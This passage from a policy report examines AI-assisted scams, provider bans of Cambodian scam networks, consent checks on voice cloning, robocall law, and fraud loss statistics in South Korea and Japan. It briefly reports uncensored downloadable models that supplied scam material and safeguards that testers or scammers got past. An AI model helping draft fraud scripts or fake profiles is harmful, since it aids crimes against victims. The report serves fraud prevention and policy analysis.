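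Most answers were of little use, with 88.5 percent scoring 1 or 2 and 5.6 percent scoring 4 or more. Two of the fourteen models were "uncensored", meaning downloadable models retrained to remove their safeguards, and 22.5 percent of their answers scored 4 or more. Under the conditions that produced the most helpful answers, average scores ranged from 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.26 for an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. One uncensored model supplied backstories for fake dating profiles but also advised the user to be honest, so some of its original training had survived.

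A determined criminal could get more help than these results show, because Mai and colleagues tried only simple ways of getting it. They also relied on experts' judgment of what a web search would have provided, and did not test it. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest. A gang that has used the same fake-prosecutor script for years needs very little advice, so a model that gives poor advice hardly hinders it. The gang would like to buy labour, which most of Squire's models supplied.

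### Networks that OpenAI shut down

AI companies publish some of the misuse they catch. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports bans on networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Cambodian scam network that was using AI to do its existing work faster and with fewer errors. The compound workers gave Gressel and colleagues a similar account.

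By early 2026, at least one network had automated some of its conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency in Cambodia that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its staff wrote some prompts by hand and left other conversations to an automated chatbot, which OpenAI considered unusual.

The most detailed case came in July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that probably worked in or near Poipet, a Cambodian town on the Thai border. Its members ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and posed as police officers to demand fines for invented crimes. They used ChatGPT to translate messages and forge passports and legal notices. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, banned the accounts and shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

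The network also used ChatGPT for office work, including records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions. Some conversations mentioned detention and attempts to escape. Police who raid a compound struggle to show who gave the orders and which workers were captives. A model provider may hold evidence of both. Messages to victims may also contain mule account numbers, which banks could use to freeze the accounts. OpenAI does not say whether it sent any account numbers to banks.

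These cases show that providers can find scam gangs, but not what share of the gangs they find. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and it estimates that the Poipet network may have contacted hundreds of people, far fewer than the 190,000 a month in the earlier example. It does not report how long the network operated before the ban, or whether its members came back. Banks and phone companies in South Korea and Singapore regularly publish totals of the accounts and lines they cut off. If AI providers had to publish similar totals, along with the average time from a gang's first message to its ban, outsiders could judge their work, and the burden on providers would be small.

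### Consent checks for cloned voices

Voice-cloning services have had weaker checks. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six of them. Its March 2025 report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concludes that four failed to take basic steps against cloning without consent. According to NBC Miami, those four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) only asked the user to tick a box confirming that the speaker had agreed. Resemble AI had a stricter check, which Consumer Reports easily bypassed. Only Descript, which required the speaker to record a specific statement of consent, had a safeguard that worked fairly well.

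Better checks were available. ElevenLabs told Proof News in 2024 that the professional version of its service, which cost $99 a month, verified the speaker's voice (*AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent*). The reporters had tested the $5 version. Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to four voice companies in April 2026 that most of the companies in the Consumer Reports test also did little to find out who their customers were (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

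Hassan asked the companies how many users they had banned for scams, how they kept those users from returning and when they reported them to the police. ElevenLabs told Axios that it blocks clones of celebrities and public figures and uses both software and staff to look for violations (*Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026). Blocking famous voices does not protect people from calls that imitate a relative. The other three companies did not immediately reply.

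Consent checks would mainly hinder scams in which the caller poses as a relative, because a fake prosecutor can use one of the thousands of stock voices that ElevenLabs offers. Hassan also asked whether the company flags audio that contains common scam phrases or impersonates a bank or government official. Flagging such audio would cover many more phone scams. A voice service receives the text before reading it aloud, and few honest customers need a voice that orders someone to move savings to a safe account. Such a filter would do less against romance scams, since the content filters that Gressel and colleagues tested missed every romance-baiting dialogue.

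### Robocall and deepfake law

Ordinary fraud law already covers scams that use cloned voices. In 2025 a New York man received a prison sentence for taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families, who said the callers had imitated their relatives' voices with AI.

American robocall law makes many AI-voice calls illegal before anyone loses money. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law that restricts automated calls. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), telemarketers need a person's written consent before calling with such a voice, even if a live agent controls it. The FCC (2024) expected the ruling to help state attorneys general pursue voice-cloning scams, because they would no longer have to prove fraud.

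The best-known case involving an AI voice was about an election. In January 2024, shortly before the ruling, the political consultant Steve Kramer sent thousands of New Hampshire voters a call that imitated President Biden's voice. A magician had made the imitation for $150. The FCC (2024) proposed a $6 million fine for showing a false caller ID rather than for imitating Biden's voice. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that a jury acquitted Kramer of the criminal charges, and that he refuses to pay the fine or the $22,500 that a federal court awarded to three voters. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more thoroughly.

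The FCC has little chance of collecting a fine from a gang in Poipet if it can't collect from a man who lives in New Orleans and admits making the calls. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) reports that the FCC has to ask the Justice Department to sue for unpaid fines. The department actively pursued only two of the nine cases it received between January 2018 and November 2023. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that a 2026 Supreme Court decision confirmed that an FCC fine is not binding until a federal court has heard the case afresh.

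Phone companies are easier to regulate than voice-cloning services because phone companies need access to the network. In August 2025, the FCC removed more than 1,300 of them from its database of approved companies, and other companies then had to refuse their calls. An industry group also traces illegal calls back from one phone company to the next until it finds where they started, and each company must respond to a trace request within 24 hours. No similar system exists for cloned voices. A voice-cloning service could add a hidden mark to its audio that lets investigators identify the service, and Hassan asked whether the companies do this.

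The European Union's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, and chatbot makers to tell users they are dealing with a machine. Scammers will ignore the first rule because disclosing a deepfake would defeat its purpose. The second is more useful because it applies to businesses that regulators can fine. Jakimenko (2026), in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, argues that the Act also lacks rules on verifying identity. The disclosure duties had applied only since August 2026, so there had been little time to enforce them. British law has no specific protection against voice cloning and relies on a patchwork that includes copyright and data protection, according to CMS's *When AI steals your voice, UK law is silent* (2026).

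### Making AI companies bear some of the loss

Britain's refund rule for banks would be hard to extend to AI companies. The two banks that handle a transfer are always on record, but victims have no record of which model wrote a scammer's words, or whether any model did. A narrower rule could work, requiring a company to pay if police trace a scam to its service and it had skipped a required check on the customer.

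Campaigners disagree with the industry about how much a company must have known to be held accountable for fraud. Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) asks regulators to hold companies accountable when they "knowingly facilitate fraud". That standard is weak against services that never check their customers, because they will seldom know that one is a scammer. In testimony to a Senate committee, Winters (2026) criticised AI companies for releasing powerful tools with little regard for foreseeable harm. A rule based on foreseeable harm would give companies a reason to check their customers, but it could also make a small developer liable for crimes it had no practical way to prevent.

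### Models that anyone can download

The main objection to all these duties is that a gang can download a model and run it on its own computers, where no provider can check its identity, read its conversations or close its account. Both studies of model behaviour support this. Most of the downloadable models in Squire's test were among the more willing sellers, and uncensored downloadable models gave Mai and colleagues the most usable material. Voice-cloning tools are also easy to obtain. Hassan's letters cite security researchers who found that even people with little money or technical skill can get tools for cloning a voice during a live call. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* describes software that clones a voice only after the speaker agrees, but a gang would choose software without that step.

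However, gangs still use the hosted services. Every recent interviewee from the scam compounds used ChatGPT, although downloadable models were available. Hosted models need no equipment or maintenance, and they may be better for some tasks. Squire reached even the downloadable models through companies that host them, and governments could require those companies to check their customers too. Each ban also costs the gang money. Suppose a verified account costs $100, about as much as the documents behind a fake dating profile. If the provider closes the account after 50 contacts, it adds $2 to the cost of each contact, which is the automated gang's whole profit per contact after the two bank controls.

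But a gang will pay that price only while the hosted model is more profitable than a downloaded one. Suppose a downloaded model persuades half as many people at the same cost. The gang's income would fall from $2.10 to $1.05 per contact, and its profit from $2.00 to $0.95. Provider controls can therefore cost this gang at most $1.05 per contact before it switches. If the downloaded model is nine tenths as persuasive, that limit is $0.21.

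The effect is smaller still for a gang that is short of mule accounts. The gang that can receive 100 payments a month would make up for the weaker model by contacting 380,000 people instead of 190,000. That costs another $19,000 and lowers its monthly profit by 5 percent, from about $381,000 to $362,000. A provider could do more damage by passing on the mule account numbers it finds than by only banning the gang's accounts, because the gang can replace a model much more easily than it can replace mule accounts. Once the gang runs a model on its own computers, the provider can no longer see those numbers. That is a reason to watch some accounts with the police before closing them, as long as victims are warned in time.

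OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that some abusers already use different models for different parts of their work. This could mean that a ban only makes them switch models, or that no downloadable model can yet do all of the work. Police could help settle this by checking seized computers to see which models the gangs ran and whether they had switched after a ban. Mai and colleagues note that incident reports rarely name the model. Providers could also publish how often banned networks return and how many people they contact before the next ban.

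An experiment could measure the quality gap between hosted and downloadable models. Volunteers who had agreed to receive test calls would talk to the best model of one kind or the other, without knowing which. If the downloadable model persuaded nearly as many of them to take a harmless step, such as installing an app, account checks would add little to the cost of phone fraud. If it persuaded far fewer, and police kept finding hosted accounts on seized computers, the checks would be worth the burden on honest customers.

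## Whether national losses have fallen

Totals of blocked numbers, frozen accounts and banned users show how hard the authorities and companies are working, but not whether people lose less money, because a gang can replace a number or switch to a different scam. A better test of a country's measures as a whole is how much its residents lose over a year or more, across every kind of scam the gangs might switch to.

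South Korea has the most encouraging figures. *Voice phishing incidents decline for 10th consecutive month…Losses down by 43%* reports 12,554 voice phishing cases from October 2025 to July 2026, 39.9 percent fewer than in the same ten months a year earlier. Losses fell by 43.2 percent, from 1.1137 trillion won to 632.4 billion won. The declines were larger over the first nine months of 2026, when cases fell by 50.2 percent and losses by 57.5 percent from a year earlier, according to 이 (2026), in *정부 '초국가범죄' 대응 1년···보이스피싱 피해액 57.5%↓*.

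Language models and voice-cloning services were cheap and easy to get throughout this period, so their availability alone does not make national losses rise. But the published totals don't separate automated calls from human ones, so they don't show how well the same controls would work against a gang that had automated its calls.

### How much of the fall came from the package

The government adopted its plan in August 2025 and added measures almost every month until the end of the year. Lee (2026) describes the plan and the police response unit that followed in September. Police also began a five-month crackdown that month, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to tackle phishing crimes as annual losses reach $575 mil* (2025).

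| Start | Measure |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | government plan and task force |
| September 2025 | police response unit with a 24-hour hotline, five-month crackdown |
| October 2025 | information-sharing platform, flight home for 64 South Koreans in Cambodia |
| November 2025 | suspension of phone numbers within ten minutes |
| December 2025 | scam warnings built into phones, joint police team with Cambodia |
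| June 2026 | account suspensions for investment, romance and other newer scams |
| August 2026 | phone companies and investigators join the platform |

The average monthly loss at each stage is based on the difference between two official totals. The last row is less exact because it relies on a rounded percentage.

| Period | Average monthly loss (won) | A year earlier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
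| October–December 2025 | 90 billion | 112 billion | −20% |
| January 2026 | 80 billion | 115 billion | −30% |
| February–July 2026 | 47 billion | 110 billion | −57% |
| August–September 2026 | about 29 billion | about 105 billion | −72% |

Cases rose steadily until September 2025, then fell 32.8 percent year on year in October, according to The Korea Times' *Voice phishing crimes drop 40% thanks to tougher measures* (2026). The number suspensions began in November and the phone warnings in December, so neither can have started the decline. The response unit, the crackdown and the return of suspects from Cambodia came early enough to have done so. Most of the fall came after January 2026. The five-month crackdown was due to end that month, but the response unit, the platform, the number suspensions and the phone warnings were running at the same time, so national totals cannot show how much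 each contributed.

Officials have credited different measures at different times. In November 2025 the police credited the response unit, which answered 98.2 percent of its hotline calls, and the return of suspects from Cambodia, Financial News reported. By September 2026 they were crediting the 24-hour hotline and the early blocking of numbers, according to Edaily's *올 들어 보이스피싱 49% 줄어…24시간 상담·번호 선제차단 효과* (2026). A month later, 이 attributed the fall to account suspensions and a new law that lets the state confiscate criminal proceeds even if the offender has died or fled abroad. The last explanation is the weakest, because the suspensions began nine months after voice phishing started to fall and were aimed at other scams.

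The information-sharing platform is the only measure whose effect has been estimated separately in won. It stopped 66.36 billion won in transfers, which accounts for at most 14 percent of the 481 billion won fall in losses. The platform may also have deterred gangs from attempting fraud, an effect that the estimate would not include.

The fall also looks larger because it is measured against a year of high losses. Losses in the first half of 2025 exceeded 640 billion won, up 98 percent on the year, according to Financial News' *Damage in the First Half Alone Reaches 640 Billion* (2025), which implies about 320 billion won in the first half of 2024. Losses in the first half of 2026 were roughly 330 billion won, so the package had only brought them back to about their level two years earlier. The late summer figures are better evidence of success, because losses of 29 billion won a month were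 a little over half the monthly average for the first half of 2024.

South Korea has seen a fall like this before. Losses in November 2022 were 40.4 billion won, down 28.2 percent from a year earlier, according to Cho, in *Last Month's Phone Financial Fraud Losses Total 40.4 Billion Won*. In 2023 the policy coordination minister, Bang Moon-kyu, told a government-wide task force that annual losses of 500 billion won were still doing significant harm, as Asia Economy's *Bang Moon-kyu* reports. A joint unit of police and prosecutors was active in the same years and booked 1,381 suspects in about four years before the government disbanded it in October 2026, according to Edaily's *보이스피싱 검경 합수단 해체…4년간 1381명 입건* (2026). Losses still reached a record 1.2578 trillion won in 2025.

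If the last three months of 2026 match August and September, the year's total will be about 500 billion won, the level that worried Bang in 2023. The gangs recovered from the earlier fall within three years, so one good year is not enough to show that the current fall will last.

### Two official counts that moved in opposite directions

Judging only by the financial regulator's figures, South Korea seemed to have nearly solved its phone fraud problem by 2022. The table compares those figures with the police's national total.

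| Year | National total (won) | FSS count (won) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 639.8 billion | 672.0 billion |
| 2020 | 700.0 billion | 235.3 billion |
| 2021 | 774.4 billion | 168.2 billion |
| 2025 | 1,257.8 billion | 433.8 billion |

Between 2019 and 2020 the FSS count fell by 65 percent while the police count rose by 9 percent. The police count every voice phishing crime they record, however the victim paid. The FSS figure covers only transfers between accounts, not cash that victims hand to a collector (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021, *Identification of Voice Characteristics of Voice Phishing Criminals*). When gangs switched to collecting cash, most losses dropped out of the FSS count, even though victims were losing more than before.

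The FSS count was higher than the police count in 2019, so it is not simply a subset of the police count. Some victims presumably asked a bank to freeze an account but never went to the police.

Case counts can mislead as badly as the choice of agency. Police recorded 37,667 cases in 2019 and about 23,400 in 2025, a fall of 38 percent, but losses nearly doubled. The average victim lost 8.62 million won in 2016 and 53.84 million in 2025, according to 최. The gangs had raised L, the amount taken from each victim in the profit formula, by far more than enough to make up for having fewer victims.

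Total losses can also fall while fraud shifts to other methods and channels. Losses in the FSS figures fell 28.5 percent in 2021, but Song reports that losses to scammers who posed as relatives on messaging apps rose 165.7 percent to 99.1 billion won, well over half of the total. Losses through banks fell 38.1 percent, while those through securities companies rose 144.4 percent.

Changes in which cases are counted can affect comparisons even over a few months. For January to July 2025, police at first reported 16,561 phishing cases, including scams by text message. When they published the 2026 figures, they used 14,707 for the same months, 박 reports. The 7,940 cases in January to July 2026 are 46 percent below the later figure, which the police used for their comparison, and 52 percent below the earlier one.

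### Other scams in South Korea

Officials call investment, romance, "no-show" and side-job scams new types of fraud and count them separately from voice phishing. In a no-show scam, a supposed customer places a large order with a shop or restaurant, asks the owner to buy other goods from a supplier who is part of the gang, and disappears once the owner has paid. In a side-job scam, victims join a team and complete "missions" for a fake job.

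Asia Economy's *Police Take Action* gives quarterly losses for these scams, so those losses can be added to the voice phishing losses for the last quarter of 2025.

| | October–December 2024 (won) | October–December 2025 (won) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice phishing | 337 billion | 271 billion | −20% |
| New types of scam | 144 billion | 333 billion | +131% |
| Both together | 481 billion | 604 billion | +26% |

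Total losses therefore rose by a quarter in the first three months of what the government presented as a success. Losses to the new scams reached 464 billion won between January and May 2026, more than the losses to voice phishing between January and July.

Some of this was probably displacement to newer scams, which were safer for the gangs because the law that lets banks freeze accounts for voice phishing did not cover all of them. The joint Korean–Cambodian police team, which has run more than 70 operations since December 2025, caught mostly people who ran these newer scams. Of its 289 suspects, 103 were involved in no-show scams, 64 in investment scams, 54 in romance scams and only 26 in voice phishing, according to RYT9's *เกาหลีใต้-กัมพูชา เดินหน้ากวาดล้างสแกมเมอร์ รวบ 289 รายในหนึ่งปี* (2026).

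But the newer scams were growing before the package existed. Their losses in the first quarter of 2025 work out to about 206 billion won, 43 percent more than in the previous quarter, while voice phishing was near its peak. Share prices also played a part. AsiaOne's *Korean retail investors lost $318m from scams during stock swing* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that scammers exploited market swings to steal from small investors. Gangs that sell fake share tips do better when the public is excited about shares, whatever banks and phone companies do about voice phishing.

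Losses from the newer scams also began to fall in 2026. They went from 333 billion won in the last quarter of 2025 to 294 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which was still 42.8 percent more than a year earlier. They then dropped from 101.8 billion in April to 68.7 billion in May. Police credited cooperation with the internet companies Naver and Kakao, which blocked scammers' accounts, and the return of 281 fugitives from abroad.

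The improvement in May may not have lasted. Investment chat rooms cost victims 336 billion won in the first half of 2026, a fifth more than a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. Police figures show that losses averaged 55.9 billion won a month from January to March and were 41.3 billion in May. If both counts cover the same cases, losses in April and June must have averaged about 63 billion won a month, more than in the first three months.

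Even so, the shift to other scams did not cancel out the fall in voice phishing in 2026. Losses to voice phishing were about 310 billion won lower in the first half of 2026 than a year before, while losses to investment chat rooms were roughly 56 billion higher. Losses to other scams would have had to grow by some 250 billion won in six months to make up the difference, but losses to all the new types together grew by only 88 billion in the first quarter.

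Since 30 June 2026, South Korea's Financial Intelligence Unit has been able to have transactions suspended on accounts used for the newer scams. By 21 August it had received 6,914 reports, and 5,018 of them had led to a suspension. The effect of these suspensions should show in losses for the second half of the year. Fewer Koreans also seem to be held in Cambodian scam centres. Reports of kidnapping or detention in scam cases fell from 477 before the joint police team started to 33 in the year after, according to The Korea Times' *Joint team of Korean, Cambodian police apprehends 289 scam suspects* (2026).

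### Rising totals in Japan

Japan's losses rose over the same period, but a change in categories makes the rise look much larger than it was. In April 2026, police made fake-police fraud its own category and began including social media investment and romance scams, previously counted separately, in special fraud.

National losses rose by 52 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from ¥119.8 billion to ¥181.6 billion, and cases rose by 18 percent, from 18,623 to 22,031. Both periods include social media scams, and the 2025 figures come from the Miyazaki Prefecture crime sheet. The national total for all of 2025, 27,832 cases and ¥142.3 billion, leaves out social media scams, so comparing it with the 2026 figures would make losses appear to be running at two and a half times the previous year's rate.

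The Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department's *令和８年上半期における特殊詐欺の認知・検挙状況等について* (2026) breaks the capital's figures down by type, using the same categories for both years.

| Tokyo, January–June | Cases, 2025 | Cases, 2026 | Change in cases | Change in losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake police | 1,083 | 709 | −34.5% | −27.5% |
| Social media investment | 405 | 793 | +95.8% | +129.2% |
| Social media romance | 127 | 253 | +99.2% | +161.7% |
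| All special fraud | 2,694 | 3,138 | +16.5% | +46.1% |

The pattern resembles South Korea's in late 2025, with fewer scams by fake officials and many more investment scams. People in Tokyo also reported 43 percent fewer suspicious calls, 16,756 compared with 29,460. Kyoto had the same mixture, with its total up 55.2 percent and fake-police cases down 10.2 percent, according to the prefecture's police.

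Most of Tokyo's increase in the first half of the year came in June. From January to May, the city had 59 more cases than in the same months of 2025, a rise of under 3 percent. In June alone it had 385 more. In July, the Tokyo police recorded 885 cases, up from 502 a year earlier. Fake-police cases rose again, from 175 to 235, and demands for payment of invented bills rose from 26 to 120. The reclassification cannot explain the jump in June, because it took effect two months earlier and the police applied it to both years.

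Controls on phone calls would have done little about the social media scams. Of Tokyo's 793 investment cases, 299 began with an advertisement, 248 with a direct message and 243 with a post. In 785 of them, the scammer and the victim were using the messaging app LINE by the time the victim lost money. Gangs that still phone people have been shifting from foreign numbers toward Japanese mobile numbers. Foreign numbers fell from 78 percent of the scam numbers that Tokyo police identified in 2025 to 68 percent in the first half of 2026, while Japanese mobile numbers rose from 12 to 21 percent.

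### What a sound comparison needs

Fraud counts can be compared between countries, or within one country before and after a new law, only if they cover the same things. They should include every way a scammer can reach a victim and every way the victim can pay. In Singapore, phone calls were the first contact in fewer than one scam in ten in the first half of 2026, while messaging platforms and social media accounted for more than half, so a count limited to calls could fall to zero while most of the fraud continued. South Korea's voice phishing figures have a milder form of this problem. 최 reports that 94 percent of cases in the first eight months of 2026 began with a call or text, but this is partly because scams that begin elsewhere are often counted in another category.

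The date used to count a case matters most for investment scams, which victims often report late. Losses counted by report date can keep rising long after a new measure has started to work, while losses counted by payment date always look lower in the latest months than they were. The British evaluation of the refund rule dealt with this by counting only losses reported within six months. South Korea's figures showing a fall in voice phishing are fairly reliable in this respect, because people who pay a fake prosecutor usually find out within days. Its figures showing a recent fall in investment scams are less reliable.

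Losses should also be measured against how much money people send, because more payments give gangs more opportunities even if each payment is as safe as before. Total losses also depend heavily on a few victims. In Tokyo, 46 cases of ¥100 million or more made up 1.5 percent of cases and 27 percent of losses in the first half of 2026, so a dozen more or fewer such cases can noticeably change the total. A study should therefore report the number of victims and the typical loss as well as the total.

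Even perfect counts would not show what caused a change. To find the cause, researchers need a measure to reach some banks, phones or regions before others, so they can compare those that have it with those that don't. Among the national studies described here, the British evaluation comes closest to showing cause because it also measured losses relative to payments, but the refund rule reached every firm on the same day. The clearest Korean evidence came from an unplanned comparison, when three crypto exchanges dropped their withdrawal delays in different months and account freezes rose sharply at each.

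South Korea had a chance to make this comparison deliberately in October 2026, when its three internet-only banks were due to install the platform's detection model. Suppose that over the next six months, losses per million payments fell from 100 to 60 at those banks and from 100 to 80 at the others. The fall of 20 at the other banks would reflect factors that affect all banks, such as raids and phone warnings. The additional fall of 20 at the internet-only banks would be the estimated effect of the model.

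That estimate would be too high if gangs responded by telling victims to pay from other banks, because losses there would rise and widen the gap. Suppose both groups would have fallen to 75 without the model, and the model only moved fraud from one group to the other. If the groups handled equal numbers of payments, the results could still be 70 and 80, even though the model had prevented no fraud. Researchers would need to check whether victims had recently opened or used accounts at other banks, and whether the combined total had fallen by more than the other measures could explain.
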